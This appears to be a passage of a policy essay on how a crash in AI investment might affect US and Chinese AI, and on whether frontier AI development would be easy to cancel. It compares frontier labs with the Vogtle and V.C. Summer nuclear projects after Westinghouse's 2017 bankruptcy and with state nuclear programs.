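Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash would make Chinese AI the standard in much of the world. American companies would raise their prices and turn to military contracts, while Chinese companies would keep selling cheap models that customers can adapt, especially in developing countries. Customers that built these models into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch. The paper argues that Chinese companies could keep selling after a crash because China's AI sector draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and makes more modest promises to investors.

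The article started from the premise that language models were reaching a plateau, but progress sped up in 2026. The rest of its argument still holds, because weak profits or expensive debt could still cause a crash. Its prediction about prices is also doubtful. Google and OpenAI both cut prices this autumn to compete for customers, and after a crash, owners of idle data centers would have good reason to rent them out cheaply.

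Chinese state funds could protect chip factories from a fall in share prices, but the labs and the companies that buy most of the compute need capital markets, so the claim that China is insulated is the weakest part of the argument. Alibaba's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2025, and that September it sold $3.2 billion of convertible bonds to investors outside China to help pay for data centers. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, where foreign investors can sell as quickly as in New York. MiniMax also earns most of its revenue abroad.

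Nearly half of what Gulf funds invested in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, and China came second, according to Arab News' *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?* (2026). Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign fund bought shares in the Chinese lab MiniMax when it listed. Funds that lost heavily on American labs might move some money to Chinese ones or cut back on both.

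The 40% fall in China's index of AI shares, which Baker described, shows that Chinese AI isn't safe from a crash, but also that Chinese models can gain users during one. Selling existing models cheaply takes much less capital than training better ones. Chatham House's case is therefore strongest on adoption, where a crash could easily help China.

An American crash would do much less to help China reach the frontier. With the leaders slowed, Chinese labs might close a gap of a few months, but they would then have to pay for their own exploratory research, with a fraction of the chips American labs have. Chatham House expects that Washington might tighten chip exports after a crash to protect its lead. But Nvidia would have unsold chips and would press for permission to sell them to China. In December 2025, Trump had already agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, one of Nvidia's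 advanced chips. If he allowed more sales after a crash, Chinese labs could get the compute that their government's money has not been able to buy.

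## Two nuclear projects after Westinghouse's bankruptcy: one abandoned, one finished

When the reactor builder Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, it was building four reactors of the same design in the American South. The owners of the two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned them that July, after spending about $9 billion. The owners of the two at Vogtle in Georgia finished theirs in 2024, for more than $30 billion. The estimated cost of finishing was almost the same at both sites, but Vogtle's owners had more customers to charge, more money from Westinghouse's parent company, and federal loan guarantees. Frontier AI has few of these protections. It also needs them less, because a lab can keep working on a reduced budget, while a reactor produces no electricity until it is finished.

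### The end of the fixed price

Westinghouse had promised to build all four reactors at fixed prices, and its Japanese parent, Toshiba, guaranteed the contracts. The promise was very risky. *Vogtle Expansion Will Continue* (Davis, 2017) reports that consultants to Georgia's regulator found that only about 40% of the design was complete when construction began and that more than 12,000 design changes followed. When Westinghouse and its construction partner drew up a realistic schedule, it became clear that Westinghouse couldn't afford to finish at the agreed price.

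Bankruptcy let Westinghouse reject the contracts, which moved most of the extra cost to the reactors' owners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina*. An AI lab that rents compute at a fixed price from a heavily indebted supplier runs a similar risk, because the price holds only while the supplier can afford to honor it.

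### Similar bills, fewer people to pay them

| Summer 2017 | V.C. Summer | Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) 55%, Santee Cooper 45% | Georgia Power 45.7%, three public or cooperative utilities 54.3% |
| Expected construction cost | $17.9 billion | About $19 billion |
| Still to spend | About $8.9 billion | $9.45 billion |
| Expected opening dates | 2022 and 2025 | 2021 and 2022 |
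| Promised by Toshiba | $2.17 billion | $3.68 billion |
| Effect on lead owner's rates so far | +18% | +5% |
| Federal loan guarantees | None | $8.3 billion |

Both groups of owners had spent about half of their expected total cost. Industrial Info Resources described Vogtle as about 66% complete that August, but such figures depend on whether they include engineering and purchased parts, so spending is a better guide. But Summer's second reactor would have opened about three years after Vogtle's, with interest building up in the meantime.

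The owners' ability to pay differed much more. Georgia Power had about three times as many customers as SCE&G, as Georgia Power (2017) noted in a regulatory filing. SCE&G's share of the remaining cost was about $4.9 billion, or $3.7 billion after the $1.2 billion that Utility Dive reported it would get from Toshiba. Georgia Power's was $4.5 billion, or $2.8 billion after Toshiba's payment. SCE&G would therefore have had to collect about four times as much from each customer, and its customers were already paying more for the project.

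SCE&G was still considering finishing one reactor when its partner, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, decided to suspend construction, according to *SCANA, Santee Cooper Halt V. C. Summer Nuclear Plant Construction* (Davis, 2017). Santee Cooper's share of the cost had risen from $5.1 billion to $8.0 billion, not including $3.4 billion of interest.

A private utility normally earns a regulated return on what it spends on construction, so it can profit from an expensive project if regulators accept the cost. Santee Cooper, which is state-owned, had no shareholders who could gain from finishing, and its customers would have had to pay. State ownership by itself doesn't make a project hard or easy to cancel, since Santee Cooper pulled out while Vogtle's public and cooperative owners stayed in.

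Customers in both states were paying for the reactors before they produced any power, so advance charges can't explain the different outcomes. SCE&G had charged its customers since 2009. After stopping work, it planned to ask regulators to let it recover another $5 billion over 60 years, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Georgia Power also expected to recover its investment if its regulator canceled Vogtle. Being able to charge customers for an unfinished plant made it easier for the companies either to continue or to quit.

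### Toshiba's payment and federal help

Toshiba's payments would have covered 39% of the remaining cost at Vogtle and 24% at Summer. But Toshiba owed Vogtle's owners the $3.68 billion whether or not they finished the project, according to Southern Company's *SO Q2 2017 Earnings Call* (2017). If they canceled, they could use the money to reduce their customers' bills. A strict comparison of the future costs and benefits of finishing would therefore have left the payment out.

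Georgia Power said it would be "fatal" if Toshiba didn't pay, and the owners agreed to stop in that case unless 90% of them voted to continue. The payment probably mattered because it kept bills low enough for regulators and the public to accept. Toshiba was in financial trouble, but it paid the last $3.225 billion on December 14, 2017, years ahead of schedule, according to Georgia CEO's *Toshiba Fulfills $3.68B Parent Guarantee Obligation for Vogtle Nuclear Expansion* (2017). Georgia's regulators voted a week later.

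The federal government had already guaranteed up to $8.3 billion of loans for Vogtle. It offered to guarantee another $3.7 billion in September 2017, two months after Summer's owners abandoned their project, and completed the deal in 2019. Energy Secretary Rick Perry justified the extra guarantees by citing national security, thousands of jobs and the need to rebuild a skilled nuclear workforce, according to the Department of Energy.

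The direct savings from the federal loan guarantees were fairly small. Georgia Power estimated that its existing guarantees would save customers about $375 million, and that each additional $1 billion in guarantees would save another $80 million. But if the owners had canceled, Georgia Power would have faced extra costs that the other owners did not, and the largest was the loss of its cheap loans. The guarantees therefore gave the company both the money to continue and a reason to do so. Federal guarantees for AI data centers could have the same effect.

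The owners of both projects also hoped for a federal tax credit of 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for eight years, but neither project could meet the 2020 deadline. Vogtle was expected to produce about 17 million megawatt-hours a year, so the credit could be worth up to about $2.4 billion. Summer's owners cited the deadline as a reason to stop, while Georgia's regulators assumed that Congress would extend it. Congress did so in February 2018, about six months after Summer's owners gave up, though Summer might still have been too expensive to finish.

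### Georgia's decision to continue

The staff of Georgia's regulator, the Public Service Commission, thought finishing Vogtle was a bad deal. They estimated that it would cost customers about $1.6 billion more than getting the power elsewhere, on average across their scenarios, and would make economic sense only if gas prices and a price on carbon were both high, according to Utility Dive. The estimate was "forward looking," so it excluded money already spent, Power Magazine reported. The staff also warned that under the existing plan Georgia Power's profits would rise as the project became more expensive.

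The staff advised canceling Vogtle unless Georgia Power accepted stricter terms. They also doubted the company's threat to abandon the project if customers did not pay the future costs. Canceling both reactors would have cost an estimated $730 million to $760 million, much less than the $9.45 billion needed to finish them, but the owners would have been left with neither reactor and expected to recover only $35 million to $115 million by selling equipment.

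On December 21, the commissioners voted unanimously to continue. They approved $7.3 billion for Georgia Power's share, after subtracting Toshiba's payment, and kept the right to review most of its overruns later. They also cut the company's profits by more than 20%, according to Davis. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *2017 News Releases* (2017) put the total reduction in what the company could collect at $1.7 billion. That amount is close to the staff's estimate of the project's loss, but the conditions mostly moved the loss from customers to shareholders and did not make the reactors cheaper.

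The commission's chairman, Stan Wise, gave the variety of energy sources and the long-term benefits as the main reasons, according to World Nuclear News' *Georgia PSC approves Vogtle completion*. Georgia Power had argued that the country needed to keep a foothold in nuclear technology while China and India expanded theirs. It also made a sunk cost argument, saying "we should not waste that investment" in reference to the billions Westinghouse and Toshiba had already lost.

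Georgia's governor also backed the project, and his office promised 6,000 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones (Georgia Office of the Governor, *Deal praises recommendation of co-owners of Vogtle 3 and 4*, 2017). South Carolina's regulators never had a comparable vote because Summer's owners stopped work immediately. About 5,100 construction workers lost their jobs.

The commissioners' best argument was that they could stop later but could hardly restart a project once its workers had left. But this argument also applies at every later vote, when the remaining cost is usually lower. In 2018 the cost forecast rose by another $2.3 billion, and the owners again voted to continue.

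Vogtle opened seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The cost was at least $11 billion more than the owners forecast in 2017. Some of the difference is probably interest, but even if only a third was extra construction cost, Georgia Power's share of that third would have roughly doubled the loss the staff predicted for its customers. The staff's advice looks better in hindsight than the commission's decision, although the reactors may be worth more than the staff assumed because demand for electricity has since grown.

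### The attempt to restart Summer

Summer may still be finished. In December 2025, Santee Cooper, which now owns both unfinished reactors, signed a preliminary agreement with the investment firm Brookfield. If Brookfield decides to finish the reactors, it will pay $2.7 billion, about 30% of what the original owners spent, and Santee Cooper aims to keep a 25% share of the plant. Santee Cooper's customers would welcome the money because about 5% of their bills still goes toward Summer's debt, according to Nuclear News' *V.C. Summer update* (2025).

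Brookfield has not yet committed to building anything. It originally had 18 to 24 months to decide, but Santee Cooper said on June 30, 2026, that the target was now the first quarter of 2028, according to the American Public Power Association. The project also needs new licenses because regulators terminated the old ones in 2019 at the owners' request, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project*.

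In May, Brookfield and a developer called The Nuclear Company formed a venture to build reactors of this design and possibly revive Summer, according to EnergyTech's *DOE Backs Westinghouse through $17.5B Loan*. In June, the federal government announced loans to buy parts for up to ten more such reactors. Westinghouse and its partner on each project must each put in $500 million before they can use the loans, according to the Department of Energy. That should make them more careful than they would be with a guarantee that put none of their own money at risk.

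### Why state nuclear programs last so long

State nuclear programs can continue for decades after the economic case for them has gone. Five conditions help them last:

- **No need for profit.** A private company that keeps losing money eventually runs out of people willing to fund it, but a ministry only needs its next budget.
- **A security purpose.** If officials believe that a program protects the country's energy supply or military strength, they can defend it even when cheaper power is available.
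- **Jobs spread across districts.** Legislators fight to keep jobs in their own areas, while each taxpayer saves very little from a cancellation.
- **Officials' reputations.** Those who approved a program would have to admit a mistake, so they may prefer to leave the decision to their successors.
- **Costly closure.** Dismantling a reactor and storing its fuel cost a lot of money, and closing early brings those bills forward.

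France's Superphénix and Japan's Monju were breeder reactors, which can make more nuclear fuel than they use. Superphénix spent more than half of its 11 years shut down, but no government decided to close it until 1997, when the Greens joined a new coalition. Monju leaked sodium in 1995 and ran for only about 250 days in 22 years before the government decided to scrap it in 2016.

Governments can still cancel state projects under these conditions. In 1993 the US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas with no direct military use, after about $2 billion had been spent and the expected total cost had passed $11 billion.

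Vogtle shows that a private project can also meet several of these conditions. Georgia Power wanted a profit, but households couldn't easily buy their electricity from anyone else, so the company could, with regulators' approval, charge them for a plant that would not have survived in a competitive market. According to the Congressional Research Service, no company had started building reactors in states where competition sets the price of power.

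### How frontier AI compares

| Condition | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No need for profit | Unmet | Labs and their owners need investors or lenders who expect to be repaid |
| Security purpose | Partly met | Armed forces use AI models but can choose between several labs |
| Jobs spread across districts | Partly met | Many states have data center projects, but finished sites employ few people |
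| Officials' reputations | Partly met | Trump has promised to win the AI race but isn't responsible for any one lab's program |
| Costly closure | Partly met | A lab that stops training still owes rent, but it has no reactor to dismantle |

The biggest difference between frontier AI and a state program is that AI companies need to make a profit. Some can tolerate losses for years, especially if a founder controls the votes, as at Meta. But Meta still earns its money from advertisers who can leave, and no law obliges customers of OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for the next model. If investors stopped believing in future profits, a lab couldn't charge the public for its research, as a regulated utility can sometimes charge its customers for a reactor through their electricity bills.

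The security purpose is the condition most likely to be fully met. American politicians already describe AI as a race with China, much as Georgia Power described nuclear power. But the Pentagon's contracts with the leading labs are tiny compared with the cost of research, and several companies can supply good models. For now, the security argument is a much stronger reason to protect the country's access to frontier AI than to protect any particular lab.

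Jobs give AI much less political protection than they gave Vogtle. Georgia's governor boasted about Vogtle's jobs, while more than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026. Construction workers and their unions may defend a half-built data center, but support could fade once construction ends. AI researchers live mostly in a few rich cities, where they could find other work.

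Zuckerberg and Altman have more of their reputations at stake in the buildout than most politicians do, so they would find it harder to admit it was a mistake, but they can keep building only while someone funds them. If the US government took stakes in AI companies, officials would also have their reputations and a public investment to protect.

Most of the cost of closing an AI lab would be financial, and a bankruptcy court could reduce what the lab owed, as one did for Westinghouse. Closing a nuclear plant also leaves used fuel, which someone must deal with even if a court reduces the owner's debts.

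Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the five conditions, so governments would not yet find it hard to cancel. It could quickly become harder to cancel if governments guaranteed its debts and the armed forces came to depend on one lab.

### Where the comparison fails

AI hardware needs replacing much sooner than a reactor. Summer's buildings and equipment have stood idle for more than nine years and may still sell for $2.7 billion. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the same money would buy more than ten times as much compute after nine years, so chips left idle that long would be almost worthless. Vogtle's owners expected their reactors to run for 60 to 80 years, but a lab has to find money for new chips about every five years. That makes an AI program easier to cancel, because investors can end it by refusing to pay for the next set.

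The same aging makes a pause harder to accept for AI chips than for reactors. Georgia Power's consultants estimated that preserving both unfinished reactors would cost $112 million plus $1.9 million a month, so a two-year pause would have cost about $158 million, less than 2% of the cost of finishing. The estimate left out many other expenses, and the owners rejected a pause partly because workers and suppliers might not have come back. A company that left $20 billion of AI chips idle for two years could then buy the same computing capacity for about $12 billion. It would have lost $8 billion of value without training any models, so it has a strong reason to keep using the chips.

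A company that stops frontier research can still use its data centers to serve existing models or rent their computing capacity to other businesses. A half-built reactor has little use unless it is finished, and Vogtle's owners expected to recover at most about 1% of their spending by selling equipment. Frontier AI development is therefore easier to cancel than a reactor, because the company doesn't have to write off everything it has built.

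Growing revenue, by contrast, makes AI much harder to cancel than a reactor that has yet to open. Vogtle earned nothing from electricity until its first new reactor opened, and regulators had to judge the project by forecasts. A lab can sell one model while it develops the next, and Anthropic already earns billions of dollars a month this way. That income pays for some research directly and gives investors better evidence than a promise about the 2030s. A lab that stopped developing models would also probably lose its customers to a competitor with a better one.

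A reduced budget is also far more useful to an AI lab than to a reactor project. Vogtle's owners could not have finished even one reactor with half of the remaining $9.45 billion, because finishing one and canceling the other would have cost at least $6.2 billion. A lab with half its budget might fall behind, but it could still run experiments, improve its algorithms and train a smaller model. This makes deep cuts easier to impose on a lab and a complete halt less likely.

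No single vote could end frontier AI, either. If Georgia's commissioners had rejected Vogtle's new budget, the other owners would have abandoned the project too. But AI research is spread across several companies and at least two countries, and many of the methods are public. A government could close one lab or even ban frontier training at home, but it couldn't stop the work everywhere.

A failure would also affect the survivors differently in AI. After Summer's owners abandoned their project, Georgia Power warned that it would have to handle licensing changes alone, that parts might cost more, and that it could end up with a design hardly anyone else used. If an AI lab failed, its rivals could hire its researchers, win its customers and rent its chips, perhaps at a discount. Each failure would then make the remaining labs harder to abandon, unless it also frightened their lenders.
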